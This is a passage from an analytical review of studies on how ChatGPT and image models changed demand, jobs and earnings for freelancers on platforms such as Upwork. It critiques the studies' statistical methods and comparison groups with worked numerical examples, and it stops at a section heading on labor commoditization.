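Clients can ask for one of three levels of experience, which Teutloff and colleagues call novice, intermediate and veteran. A client who picks novice offers to "hire an inexperienced freelancer cheaply", so a change in the number of novice posts may partly reflect a change in the number of low-paid jobs.

The table gives estimates in log points from the main regression, run once for each level, along with the sums that show how the posts themselves changed.

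| | Novice | Intermediate | Veteran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in unaffected posts | +0.29 | +0.13 | +0.17 |
| Extra change in complementary posts | −0.16 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| **Change in complementary posts** | **+0.13** | **+0.10** | **+0.13** |
| Extra change in substitutable posts | −0.19 | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| **Change in substitutable posts** | **+0.10** | **−0.15** | **−0.13** |

In complementary skills, posts for novices and posts for veterans each rose by 0.13 log points, or 14%. Novice posts in unaffected skills rose by 34%, so the abstract's statement that demand for novices in complementary skills "declined in general" is true only relative to unaffected skills. Novice posts went from about 16 a week to 18 in a typical complementary cluster, compared with 19 to 26 in a typical unaffected one.

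The relative figure holds if novice posts for programming would have grown by 34% without ChatGPT. In that case, ChatGPT reduced them by about 15% relative to that level. The 34% growth is a strong assumption, though, because novice posts in unaffected skills grew unusually fast, at roughly twice the rate of intermediate or veteran posts in the same skills. Something particular to that work, such as an influx of clients with small budgets for design jobs, could have created the gap even if ChatGPT did not reduce demand for novice programmers. The event-study plot combines all experience levels, so it can't show whether novice posts followed parallel trends before the launch.

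The estimate is also fragile, because its standard error is 0.07 and it only just passes the usual test of significance. It is the only significant one of seven estimates for complementary skills, one for each job length and experience level. If ChatGPT had no effect and the seven were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 30%. The estimates also don't establish that novices did worse than veterans, because the gap between the two groups' estimates is 0.12, with a margin of error of about 0.17 either way if the errors are independent.

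Later papers mostly leave out the comparison. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a paper on markets for AI labor, cites the study as showing higher demand for skilled workers in complementary jobs and lower demand for novices. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which shares two authors with the original study, also says that demand for novices decreased, although its abstract calls the evidence "mild".

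The news releases contradict each other on which freelancers lost more. According to Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, demand for substitutable skills fell most for experienced workers, while companies wanting complementary skills looked for more experienced professionals. The University of Copenhagen release reports a particularly strong decline in jobs aimed at freelancers with limited experience, and does not restrict this to complementary skills.

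For substitutable skills, the first release matches the order of the estimates. Veteran posts fell by about 12% and intermediate posts by 14%, while novice posts rose by 11%. On these figures, clients who still posted writing and translation jobs were a little more likely than before to accept a beginner. With only 12 clusters, however, none of the three changes is clearly different from zero, and there was no significant difference between novices and the other levels.

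The claim about complementary skills has less support. Posts at all three experience levels grew by similar amounts, so the mix hardly changed. The study also interprets its results as a shift toward more specialized expertise. The growth in machine learning and chatbot posts may support that reading, but the nearly unchanged mix of experience levels does not.

Demand for experienced freelancers grew in skills that ChatGPT speeds up, but with no visible benefit from AI. Veteran posts in these complementary skills rose by 14%, while veteran posts in unaffected skills rose by 19%. The relative effect is −4%, with a margin of error from −13% to +6%. A large gain from ChatGPT is therefore unlikely, at least in the average cluster up to September 2023, and a moderate loss is possible. Freelancers also don't have to match the experience level a client asks for, so a veteran short of work could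 have taken an intermediate job without the posts showing it. Studies that measure experience by freelancers' own records reach conflicting conclusions.

Teutloff and colleagues interpreted the novice result as a decline and tried to explain it, because it seemed to conflict with experiments in which AI helped beginners most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe one in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents by 15% on average and by up to 30% for the less experienced. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on who gets the tool. If a company gives ChatGPT to its own junior staff, they may be able to write the short script it would once have posted as a cheap job. AI would then make junior employees more productive while reducing the need for novice freelancers.

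The explanation is plausible, but the study has no data on clients' own staff, and evidence from regular employment is mixed. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations, relative to other workers. If juniors with ChatGPT were taking over freelancers' work, one might expect companies to want more of them. But the review also cites a study in which companies that adopted AI hired fewer juniors but did not lose existing ones any faster, so those already employed could have been doing more. Clients may also have used ChatGPT to do the small jobs themselves, without involving a junior employee.

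## Contracts and earnings of individual freelancers

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers month by month. They report that after ChatGPT's launch, writers and editors started 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, compared with freelancers in less affected occupations. Freelancers with strong records seemed to lose at least as much as the rest.

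The 2% fall looks much smaller than the 21% fall in posts that Demirci and colleagues found. Most of the gap comes from an unusual scale, on which a large percentage fall can look small. In the paper's own reanalysis, which used a method suited to counts, the number of jobs fell by about 14%.

### Eighty thousand work histories

The study used the profiles of 568,647 freelancers, downloaded from Upwork in April 2023. Each profile lists the freelancer's past jobs and what each one paid, so a single download was enough to reconstruct earlier months. The study kept only freelancers who had completed at least one job and worked in only one field. Because some freelancers invent jobs to improve their records, it also dropped anyone whose first job paid less than 5% or more than 500% of the average for their first five jobs.

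The exposed group is freelancers who offer writing, editing and proofreading. The comparison group is nearly all other freelancers except designers and artists, whom image models had already affected. It must include most programmers, since the analysis covers 195 of Upwork's 215 occupations. ChatGPT may have affected some of the comparison group too, so the authors regard their estimates as a lower bound on its effect.

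The main analysis runs from January 2022 to April 2023, which includes only five months after the launch. The regression uses a separate baseline for each freelancer and each month, and it adjusts for the freelancer's ratings, earlier income and number of previous jobs. On average, freelancers started 0.35 jobs and earned $181 a month, and they started no job in 82% of months.

The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in parentheses. The second column shows a separate test on designers, image editors and artists after April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

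| | ChatGPT: writing and editing | Image models: design and art |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs started per month | −0.020 (0.004) | −0.021 (0.005) |
| Monthly earnings | −0.052 (0.016) | −0.052 (0.019) |
| Chance of starting any job that month | −0.012 (0.002) | −0.014 (0.003) |
| Jobs, in months with work | −0.047 (0.011) | −0.018 (0.009) |
| Earnings, in months with work | −0.051 (0.033) | −0.028 (0.019) |

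The evidence for a fall in jobs is stronger than the evidence for a fall in earnings. In months when writers had work, the fall in their earnings was not statistically significant. Without adjustments for ratings and past work, the overall fall in earnings (0.035) was no longer significant, while the fall in jobs (0.015) remained significant.

### Why a second date helps

A change in Upwork's fees or a winter lull could also have hurt writers in December 2022. The image test makes such explanations less likely, because designers' losses began months earlier and would require a separate explanation. Its comparison group was also less exposed to the technology, since few clients could replace a bookkeeper or a programmer with Midjourney, whereas ChatGPT could do a little of almost every freelancer's work.

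Both tests show losses, but the near-identical size of the estimates in the two columns is probably a coincidence. In the first version of the paper, which has the same title, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) reported the same losses for writing as in the final version but much larger losses for image work, −0.037 for jobs and −0.094 for earnings.

The dates are also imprecise. Midjourney opened to the public only in July 2022, so the first months of the "after" period include many clients who had no image model. A slow decline in creative work after the pandemic boom could have affected both designers and writers, although in both tests the exposed and comparison groups followed similar trends before the launch.

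A further check for seasonal changes compared the exposed freelancers with themselves in the same months a year earlier. Writers' jobs fell by 0.015 and their earnings by 0.095. This comparison removes the effect of the holidays, but it leaves out the other occupations, so a general slump on Upwork would look like an effect of AI.

### Two percent or fourteen

Most freelancers had no new job in most months, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the paper uses the inverse hyperbolic sine, log(*y* + √(*y*² + 1)), instead of an ordinary logarithm. This function equals 0 when *y* is 0 and behaves like a logarithm when *y* is large. The paper interprets the results as percentages.

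With so many zeros, it is wrong to read a change on the transformed scale as a percentage change. In an invented example, 20 of 100 writers start one job each in a month before ChatGPT arrives, and only 18 do afterwards. The number of jobs has fallen by 10%. On the transformed scale, one job counts as 0.88 and no job as 0, so the average falls from 0.176 to 0.159. That change of about −0.018 looks like a fall of 2%.

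Chen and Roth (2022) prove in *Logs with zeros?* that the problem affects every transformation of this kind. If a treatment changes how many people have a value of zero, the choice of units can produce an estimated effect of any size. Multiplying the values by some factor shifts the estimate by roughly the logarithm of that factor times the change in the share of people above zero. The chance of starting a job fell by 0.012, and the logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so measuring writers' earnings in cents instead of dollars would move the estimate from −0.052 to about −0.107. The "5.2%" fall would become a fall of more than 10%.

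One remedy that Chen and Roth suggest is Poisson regression, which estimates the percentage change in an average and can handle zeros. Hui and colleagues ran one for the number of jobs and put it in their appendix. The coefficient for writing is −0.154, which converts to a fall of 14%, with a margin of error from 4% to 24%. The other estimates fit this figure reasonably well. The authors equate the drop of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of starting a job with a fall of about 10%, and writers who did have work started about 5% fewer jobs, which together make about 14%. (Using the 18% of months in which the average freelancer started a job as the base, the first figure would be 7% and the total 11%.)

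For image work, the Poisson estimate is a 5% fall in jobs, but the margin of error runs from a loss of half to a gain of three quarters. Another count model gives a 3% fall. The image test supports the claim that designers lost some work, mainly through a lower chance of starting any job, but gives little indication of how much. The paper reports no Poisson estimate for earnings, so the size of the earnings loss is uncertain for both groups.

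### Why posts fell by more

A 14% fall in writers' jobs is still smaller than the 30% fall in writing posts in Demirci and colleagues' main estimate. Both figures could be right, since posts and jobs per freelancer are different quantities.

Many posts never lead to a job, so posts can fall by a larger percentage than hires. Suppose 100 posts lead to 25 hires, roughly the rate on the marketplace Demirci and colleagues studied, and ChatGPT then removes 20 posts, 18 of which would not have led to a hire. Posts fall by 20%, while hires fall from 25 to 23, or 8%.

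The number of freelancers can change as well. If 100 writers do one job each a month, and a year later 85 writers do 0.95 jobs each, jobs per writer have fallen by 5%, but total jobs have fallen by 19%. Hui and colleagues' sample is poorly suited to detecting a drop in the number of freelancers because it includes only people who still had a profile in April 2023 and had completed at least one job. It leaves out writers who closed their accounts after losing every client, and beginners who would otherwise have won their first job in early 2023. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites research that found some freelancers left a platform after demand fell.

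Others changed fields. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of company spending, cites evidence that ChatGPT helped freelancers move into programming. Because the sample is limited to people in one field, it excludes a writer who now offers both services and counts one who has switched completely as a programmer from the start.

The comparison groups and periods also differ. If ChatGPT reduced demand for programmers, comparing writers with a group that includes programmers understates the writers' loss. Demirci and colleagues used data entry, audio and video work as their comparison group, and followed job posts for eight months rather than five. Since writers' losses were still growing in April 2023, the shorter period would also make the average loss smaller.

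### Losses by past record

Hui and colleagues tested whether a good record protected freelancers by checking whether the effect of AI varied with six measures of quality. A negative number in the table means that freelancers who scored higher lost more. Estimates in bold are significant at the 5% level.

| Measure of quality | Writing: jobs | Writing: earnings | Image work: jobs | Image work: earnings |
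|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of past jobs | −0.002 (0.003) | −0.015 (0.013) | 0.004 (0.002) | 0.007 (0.011) |
| Past earnings on Upwork | **−0.005** (0.002) | −0.017 (0.009) | **−0.011** (0.002) | **−0.033** (0.008) |
| Experience level that past clients asked for | **−0.012** (0.006) | −0.027 (0.017) | **−0.031** (0.009) | **−0.088** (0.040) |
| "Top Rated" badge | **−0.024** (0.007) | **−0.087** (0.033) | −0.005 (0.005) | −0.039 (0.033) |
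| Hourly rate | **−0.010** (0.003) | **−0.043** (0.018) | −0.005 (0.005) | −0.014 (0.019) |
| Job success rate | **−0.028** (0.007) | **−0.107** (0.030) | **−0.025** (0.005) | **−0.097** (0.037) |

None of the 24 estimates shows that better freelancers were significantly protected from losses, and 14 show that they lost significantly more. This pattern is clearest for writers' jobs, where five of the six measures show significantly larger losses for better freelancers. The results are less consistent for earnings and image work, and the authors call the evidence that top freelancers lost more "suggestive".

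Experience in the plainest sense, the number of past jobs, made no detectable difference. Neither did two further measures in the first version, where Hui and colleagues compared writers above and below the median. Writers with higher average ratings, or more years on Upwork, fared about the same as the others. (Ratings are so uniformly high that they had little chance of showing a difference.)

The job success rate is also a doubtful measure of quality, even though the estimates based on it are large. It averages 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46, so most freelancers must be near one end or the other. The zeros are probably people without enough jobs to have a score, so the measure may mostly separate active freelancers from inactive ones. When the first version split writers at the median, the difference in jobs by success rate was close to zero.

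News coverage has exaggerated the result for past earnings. Past earnings and job opportunities are both on the log-like scale, so a coefficient of −0.005 means that each 1% increase in past earnings brings an additional 0.005% drop in job opportunities. Even a writer with ten times the past earnings of another would lose only about 0.012 more on that scale. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a news release from the journal's publisher, quotes Hui as saying that the additional drop is 0.5%, which is a hundred times larger, and the paper contains the same statement. At that rate, a writer with 20% higher past earnings would lose an extra 10% of jobs.

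The scale causes a more serious problem here, because better freelancers usually have more work to lose. Suppose 5 of 100 occasional writers and 40 of 100 established writers start a job in a given month, and each group then loses 10% of its jobs. The transformed average falls by 0.004 for the occasional writers and by 0.035 for the established ones. The same 10% loss would look eight times as large for the better freelancers.

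The estimates are −0.017 for writers without a badge and −0.041 for writers with one. If badge holders ordinarily get about two and a half times as many jobs as other writers, both groups lost about the same share of their work. If they get more than that, badge holders lost a smaller share. The table is good evidence that established writers lost jobs too, but it doesn't show whether they lost a larger share than others. A Poisson regression for each level of quality would help, but the paper reports one only for the average freelancer.

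### Reversion to the mean

Successful freelancers can lose work even if AI has no effect on demand, because some of their success may have been luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose every writer on a site is equally good and averages 10 jobs a year, but gets 14 in a lucky year, 10 in an ordinary one and 6 in an unlucky one. If a researcher picks out the "top" writers, those who had 14 jobs last year, they will average 10 this year, a fall of 29%. The "worst" writers will rise from 6 to 10, a gain of 67%. When writers also differ in skill, the fall is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

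The usual remedy is to compare top writers with equally successful freelancers in unexposed work. In this invented example AI has no effect on anyone:

| Freelancers with 14 jobs last year | Their usual average | Jobs this year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 10 | 10 | −4 |
| Video editors in a similar market | 10 | 10 | −4 |
| Video editors in a busier market | 14 | 14 | 0 |

Compared with the first group of editors, the writers show no extra loss, which is correct. If AI had taken two jobs from each writer, the writers would have lost six and the comparison would correctly give two. Compared with the second group, the writers seem to lose four jobs to AI, because 14 jobs was an ordinary year for those editors, not a lucky one, and no drop was expected. Garrido, a health policy researcher, describes the same problem in hospital studies, where matching people from two populations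 with different averages can show an effect that doesn't exist.

*Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (Ham and Miratrix, 2022) shows that matching people on past results helps more when those results are a reliable guide to lasting differences between them. If the two groups would have followed parallel trends anyway, matching can bias a comparison that was already sound. As a check, Hui and colleagues matched freelancers partly on past work and income, and the estimated fall in writers' earnings grew from 0.052 to 0.074. The larger estimate isn't necessarily better, because the two groups had already moved together before the launch.

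Regression to the mean could distort the comparison by quality more than the average effect, which doesn't single out people who had a good year. To correct for it, the regression needs a term for how top freelancers in other occupations did after the launch. The published tables list no such term. If the regression omitted it, some of the extra loss among top writers could be regression to the mean.

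How much reversion to the mean matters depends on the measure. Past earnings cover a freelancer's whole time on Upwork up to ChatGPT's launch, so one lucky year makes little difference for a veteran but is most of the record for someone who joined in 2022. The badge, hourly rate and success rate were recorded in April 2023, five months after the launch. Writers who still had a badge then had probably done fairly well since the launch, which would understate their losses rather than exaggerate them. Reversion is therefore a poor explanation for the badge result, though the problem of scale remains.

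### The authors' later reading

*Is generative AI a job killer?*, a later Brookings article for policymakers by the same authors, states without the earlier caution that high-skill freelancers were "disproportionately affected". It lists client feedback among the measures that show this, which is true of the success rate but not of average ratings. It also says that losses were still growing at the end of the data and may accelerate.

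Their preferred explanation is that AI is "leveling the playing field". A weaker writer with ChatGPT can produce text close to an expert's, so clients see less reason to pay for a reputation. The 2024 paper treats this as one of several possibilities. Top freelancers may instead have specialized in jobs that AI happened to do well, or they may have lost clients because they kept their prices high when a cheap substitute appeared. The authors had no data on who used AI, and wrote that they could not distinguish between these explanations.

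Later evidence gives the leveling account some support. A 2026 test on Upwork contracts, summarized by UCLA Anderson Review, found that stronger profiles had lost part of their advantage in getting hired. But writers without a badge also lost jobs after ChatGPT's launch, so even if AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers, the weaker ones did not, on average, end up with more work.

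## Translators, web developers and moves between skills

Hui and colleagues compared writers with nearly every other kind of freelancer, including programmers, so their study doesn't show how programmers fared. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2024), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, studied translators and web developers separately on a large, unnamed site. Compared with freelancers in construction design, translators took on fewer jobs after ChatGPT's launch and web developers took on more. Qiao and colleagues argue that web developers will lose work too once AI is good enough at their job, a point they think it has already reached for translators.

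### The inflection point

In their model, AI affects freelancers in two ways. It does part of the work, which makes each job cheaper to complete, and it lets some clients manage without a freelancer, which shrinks the market. Freelancers gain as long as the savings outweigh the lost clients. The two effects of a further improvement in AI cancel out at the inflection point, and every improvement beyond it leaves freelancers worse off.

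In symbols, *a* is the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, and *c* is what the whole job costs a freelancer without AI, mostly in time. With AI the cost falls to (1 − *a*)*c*. *S*(*a*) stands for the size of the market, which shrinks as *a* rises. If *n* equally good freelancers compete, the standard solution for the number of jobs each one does is

*q* = (*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*) / (*b*(*n* + 1))

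where *b* measures how quickly the price drops as freelancers offer more work. A small improvement in AI raises the top line by *c*, through lower costs, and reduces it through *S*′(*a*), the rate at which the market shrinks. Jobs and profit per freelancer therefore rise until *S*′(*a*) + *c* = 0, which is the inflection point.

In an invented example with nine freelancers, *c* = $40, *b* = 1 and *S*(*a*) = 100 − 50*a*², the inflection point is at 40%.

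| Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs per freelancer | Price per job | Cost per job | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | $46.00 | $40 | $36 |
| 40% | 6.8 | $30.80 | $24 | $46 |
| 80% | 6.0 | $14.00 | $8 | $36 |
| 100% | 5.0 | $5.00 | $0 | $25 |

Profit here means pay minus the cost of the freelancer's time. By the inflection point, total pay per freelancer has already dropped from $276 to $209, because competition makes freelancers pass most of the savings on to clients. Freelance sites record pay, not profit, so lower pay alone doesn't prove that an occupation has passed its inflection point, and a fall in jobs per freelancer is a better sign.

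The turning point follows from the authors' assumption that the market shrinks slowly at first and faster later, as clients recommend AI to one another and companies build software around it. If clients left quickly from the start, freelancers would never have a good phase. The authors acknowledge that the model can't predict where any occupation's inflection point lies.

### Fewer jobs for translators, more for web developers

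Qiao and colleagues collected freelancers' work histories for May to October 2022 and January to October 2023, leaving out November and December 2022 because of the holidays. They matched translators and web developers with construction designers who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of past jobs. The translation comparison has 2,276 freelancers and the web development comparison has 3,139. Both count only jobs in a freelancer's main field.

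The table gives the main estimates in log points, with two checks. The first allows each field its own trend, and the second compares each field with a weighted group that tracked it closely before the launch.

| | Translators: jobs | Translators: earnings | Web developers: jobs | Web developers: earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.094 | −0.353 | +0.062 | +0.510 |
| Separate trends | −0.064 | −0.277 | +0.042 | +0.382 |
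| Weighted comparison | −0.055 | −0.168 | +0.038 | +0.208 |

The paper converts its main estimates to a 9% fall in jobs and a 30% fall in earnings for translators, and rises of 6% and 67% for web developers. As in the study by Hui and colleagues, freelancers took no job in most months, so the logarithm must have been adjusted for zeros, probably by adding 1 first. This makes the percentages unreliable, though the direction is the same in every row.

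Suppose 20 of 100 developers take one $600 job each in a month before ChatGPT, and 26 do so in a month afterward. Jobs and earnings have both risen by 30%. On the adjusted scale, however, the average rises by 0.04 for jobs and 0.38 for earnings, which look like gains of 4% and 47%. The published gains of 6% for jobs and 67% for earnings show the same pattern, so the first is probably too low and the second too high.

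Construction design is also a questionable comparison group. It was chosen because ChatGPT could do little of the work and because its trend matched those of the other two fields before the launch. But when eleven more fields were compared with it, nine gained jobs relative to it. Photography gained the most, 0.214 log points, although ChatGPT can't take photographs. A simpler explanation for at least part of these gains is that construction designers did poorly in 2023, which would make almost any other field look good by comparison.

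Web development had the second-smallest gain among the ten fields that gained, so web developers would have done worse than a typical field in that group. That would fit the relative fall in software posts that Demirci and colleagues found. The web developers' gain was already close to its full size in January 2023. Qiao and colleagues suggest that developers could use ChatGPT immediately, but their main data include no earlier January, so a winter lull in construction design could have produced the same jump.

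The gain, if real, applies to people who were already working as web developers. The site's download limits prevented a full count of web development jobs, so individual developers could have gained while the overall market shrank.

The authors tested their model with a second improvement, the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Translators lost a little more work, while web developers' jobs changed by only 0.001. This could mean that web development was close to the model's inflection point, where profit levels off, or that GPT-4 made no difference to these jobs. As the model predicts, no field went from losing work after the first release to gaining it after the second. The evidence that fields switched from gains to losses is weak, because none of the four that the authors describe as doing so had a fall in jobs after GPT-4 that was significant at the usual 5% level.

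### What experience was worth in each field

Qiao and colleagues count a freelancer as experienced if they had taken more jobs in their field before the launch than the median freelancer. These are the estimates in log points, with standard errors in parentheses:

| | Less experienced | Experienced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators: jobs | −0.044 | −0.146 | −0.102 (0.028) |
| Translators: earnings | −0.235 | −0.476 | −0.241 (0.144) |
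| Web developers: jobs | +0.058 | +0.067 | +0.009 (0.023) |
| Web developers: earnings | +0.530 | +0.488 | −0.042 (0.132) |

Experienced translators lost significantly more jobs than less experienced ones, while the difference in earnings is less certain. The paper suggests that ChatGPT translated so well that experience stopped being much of an advantage. Experienced translators may also have expected demand to fall and left for other work. The regression controls for how experienced construction designers did after ChatGPT's launch, so regression to the mean is less of a concern than in the comparison by Hui and colleagues.

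This comparison has the same problem of scale. The fall in jobs was about 3.3 times as large for experienced translators as for the others, so if experienced translators normally had 3.3 times as many jobs, both groups lost the same share.

The same reasoning applies to the result for web developers. Qiao and colleagues found no difference between experienced and less experienced developers, and concluded that the boost from ChatGPT depends little on experience. But if experienced developers normally had more jobs, equal gains on this scale mean that they gained a smaller percentage than the less experienced ones. The margin of error also allows for a moderate difference in either direction.

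When AI complements a skill, the gains don't have to go mainly to the most experienced freelancers. Such a skill still requires an expert, but everyone in the web development sample already worked in the field, and a developer with few past jobs on the site may have been expert enough. In a skill that AI can replace, such as translation, a long record did not prevent losses. Neither result shows what happens when newcomers to the occupation start competing for jobs, because the model keeps the number of freelancers fixed.

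### Moves into programming

Liu and colleagues found signs of such competition in 1.6 million job posts from September 2021 to August 2023. They called a group of jobs programming-intensive if more than half of its skill tags involved programming. All the programming-intensive groups also count as exposed to ChatGPT. The table shows their estimates converted to percentages.

| Change relative to less exposed work | Posts | Bids | Bids per post |
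|---|---|---|---|
| All exposed work | −20% | −15% | +15% |
| Programming-intensive work | −18% | −8% | +22% |
| Other exposed work | −21% | −21% | +9% |

(The columns do not divide exactly because the authors added 1 before taking logarithms and averaged over groups of very different sizes.)

Clients cut back on programming about as much as on other exposed work, but freelancers kept bidding for it. The total value of completed contracts in exposed work fell by 0.315 log points, or 27%. Liu and colleagues treat the drop as 31.5% and estimate a loss of about $10.3 million a year across the site. Using 27%, the same method gives about $8.3 million.

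Freelancers had a reason to move into programming, where jobs paid $345 on average, compared with $239 for other jobs, and ChatGPT could now write some of the code for them. New sign-ups don't seem to explain the extra bids on programming jobs, since sign-ups changed about as much in programming as in other exposed work. Liu and colleagues conclude that freelancers already on the site were moving into programming, which also makes it harder to compare exposed fields.

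To follow individuals, they measured the share of programming tags in the jobs each freelancer bid on. After the launch, this share rose by 2.3 percentage points more for freelancers who had bid only on exposed work than for those who had bid only on other work. Freelancers who had earned money on the site before the launch moved the most:

| Freelancers | Programming share before | Change linked to exposure |
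|---|---|---|
| Rated 5 stars | 36% | +7.0 points |
| Lower rating or none | 28% | +1.4 points |
| Had earned money before the launch | 39% | +10.8 points |
| Had earned nothing before the launch | not given | −0.7 points |

These figures are weaker evidence of career changes than they seem. Because programming counts as exposed work, the exposed freelancers include people who already programmed. A web designer who goes from writing code in a third of their jobs to half of them would raise the average as much as a copywriter trying code for the first time. The higher starting shares among the successful freelancers suggest many of them had programmed before.

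Freelancers who shifted toward programming earned about 12% more per bid, and their total earnings did not fall significantly. Those who stayed in work exposed to AI lost about a fifth of their earnings compared with freelancers who had bid only on less exposed work. The freelancers who moved may have been the most capable or determined, so learning to code didn't necessarily cause the difference.

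An experiment provides better evidence that ChatGPT helps people do technical work they weren't trained for. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues set 573 consultants data science tasks outside their skills and gave some of them access to ChatGPT and training in its use. Those consultants did better than the control group on all three tasks, but not as well as professional data scientists. There was no evidence that they were better at answering technical questions afterward without ChatGPT. An experienced programmer would therefore keep an advantage over a newcomer using ChatGPT, at least where the client can tell the difference.

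Perhaps few freelancers are using AI to learn a new trade. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026), a study of freelance knowledge workers, found that learning was among the benefits participants mentioned most, but that only 12% reported actively using AI to expand their skills.

### Where established freelancers sent their bids

Research on Upwork gives a different picture of who moves. Yiu, Seamans and colleagues studied freelancers who were already active there before ChatGPT. *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, published in *Organization Science*, is the newest version of their 2024 paper *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*. It finds that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their earlier fields and aimed more of their bids at higher-value contracts. High-skill freelancers were less likely to cut back their activity, change fields or move upmarket. The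 researchers think these freelancers have more to lose by changing fields because their skills are specific to the work they already do.

In the May 2025 version, by contrast, freelancers in fields that attracted more competitors shifted toward lower-value jobs. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reported that the shift was strongest among higher-skilled freelancers, who sent a smaller share of their bids to jobs worth over $1,000. The older version groups freelancers by whether demand fell or supply rose in their field, while the newest groups them by how exposed their earlier work was to AI. The results could therefore both be correct, but the reversal is a reason for caution about either. Bids also show only which contracts freelancers wanted, not which they won.

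Knowledge at Wharton, drawing on an earlier version of the study, reported that established freelancers sent 51% to 62% fewer bids after the launch, in data on 312,143 freelancers. Total contracts and earnings on the site held steady, so the fall in bids doesn't mean that half the work disappeared. Liu and colleagues found a fall of only about 15% on their site, but they counted all bids, including newcomers', and compared exposed work with other work.

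Some of the drop on Upwork would probably have happened without ChatGPT, because many freelancers bid for a few months and then leave. Conference slides by Yiu and colleagues from October 2024 describe a correction that uses June 2021 to May 2022 as a comparison period. The correction works if, without ChatGPT, freelancers would have left at the same rate in both periods. If the end of the pandemic boom in online hiring drove more of them away in the later period, the estimated effect of ChatGPT includes some of those departures.

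Liu and colleagues found that skilled freelancers moved the most, whereas Yiu and colleagues found that they moved the least, but the two teams define both skill and movement differently. In their slides, Yiu and colleagues count freelancers as high-skill if their past clients asked for a high level of skill. Liu and colleagues count anyone with a five-star rating or any past earnings as skilled, which mostly separates freelancers who had won work from those who hadn't. They also measure only moves into programming, while Yiu and colleagues look at any change of field. A specialist in tax translation might well stay in that field while a moderately successful generalist tries web development. According to the slides, experienced and high-skill freelancers were more likely to adopt AI within their existing fields.

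### How newcomers can crowd out an experienced programmer

An experienced programmer can lose work to newcomers even if clients post as many programming jobs as before. Suppose a site has 100 programming posts a month, each leading to a hire, and a typical post draws bids from 10 experienced programmers and 10 beginners. Suppose also that clients are three times as likely to pick any given experienced bidder as any given beginner.

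1. **Before ChatGPT:** Each experienced bidder counts as three beginners, so the competition on a post adds up to 10 × 3 + 10 = 40. An experienced programmer's chance is 3 in 40, or 7.5%. Someone who bids on 20 jobs a month wins 1.5 of them.
2. **Newcomers arrive:** ChatGPT helps writers and designers produce working code, and 10 of them now bid on each post too. The total rises to 50, and the experienced programmer's chance drops to 6%, or 1.2 jobs a month.
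3. **The quality gap narrows:** With AI, the beginners and newcomers write better proposals and better code. Clients are now only twice as likely to choose an experienced programmer, whose chance becomes 2 in 40, or 5%. The same 20 bids win one job.

The experienced programmer has lost a third of their work even though demand has not fallen and clients still prefer them to any other bidder. If the number of bids stayed the same, job posts would have to rise by half to restore the original 1.5 jobs. Finishing each job faster leaves the programmer time to send more bids, but competitors can also send more.

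New entrants have the same effect in the inflection-point model. In the example with nine freelancers, each did 6.0 jobs without AI and 6.8 at the inflection point. If two more join at that point, each does 5.7, fewer than without AI, even though AI has made the work cheaper and total sales have grown.

Liu and colleagues found that programming posts drew 22% more bids each. If the same share of posts led to a hire, this would cut the average bid's chance of success by about 18%. The average doesn't show how the loss varied with experience, but experienced programmers would have lost less than 18% if clients could easily spot the weaker bids. Knowledge at Wharton describes a "pronounced" increase in the number of freelancers bidding on Upwork in software development and data analytics, where demand had changed less, with the largest increase among international freelancers.

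### Web development since 2023

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle whether later models have pushed web development past its inflection point. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* comes closest, comparing how heavily people used ChatGPT for different kinds of work in the second half of 2025 with how each kind's share of Upwork posts had changed since early 2023. Its published counts imply that 43 of 63 categories fit a pattern in which work often done with ChatGPT lost share and work seldom done with it gained share. One would expect this pattern if clients were doing more of the work themselves, but the other 20 categories don't fit it, and the comparison covers all freelance work, not just web development.

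The test of the model is whether better AI reduces each developer's number of jobs and profit. A falling share of posts for web development would not show this, because a category can lose share while its posts and its freelancers' profits grow. Testing the model would require following individual developers through the release of newer AI models, as Qiao and colleagues did for GPT-4, but with a better comparison group than construction design.

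The answer may also differ between jobs within web development. The Upwork study suggests that freelancers may keep a larger role in specialized implementation than in tasks people readily do with ChatGPT. A bakery owner who wants a simple page with opening hours may no longer need a developer, while a shop that has to connect its website to an old stock system still does. The model treats an occupation as a single kind of job, so it can't represent a field where only some jobs have passed the inflection point.

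## What clients pay for: credentials, reputation and price

Newcomers threaten experienced freelancers more if clients see less difference between bidders. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) looked for such a change on Upwork in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, following 49,610 freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from the first quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026. They conclude that in the work most exposed to AI, a strong profile is less of an advantage than it was, and clients have shifted toward cheaper freelancers.

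The shift toward cheaper freelancers is clear only in the last year of the data. The headline figures on profiles are weaker evidence than they seem, because they largely reflect the fall in demand for work exposed to AI. Two other studies of Freelancer.com found that clients relied more on reputation after AI writing tools arrived, and that tailored cover letters lost much of their value.

### Labor commoditization

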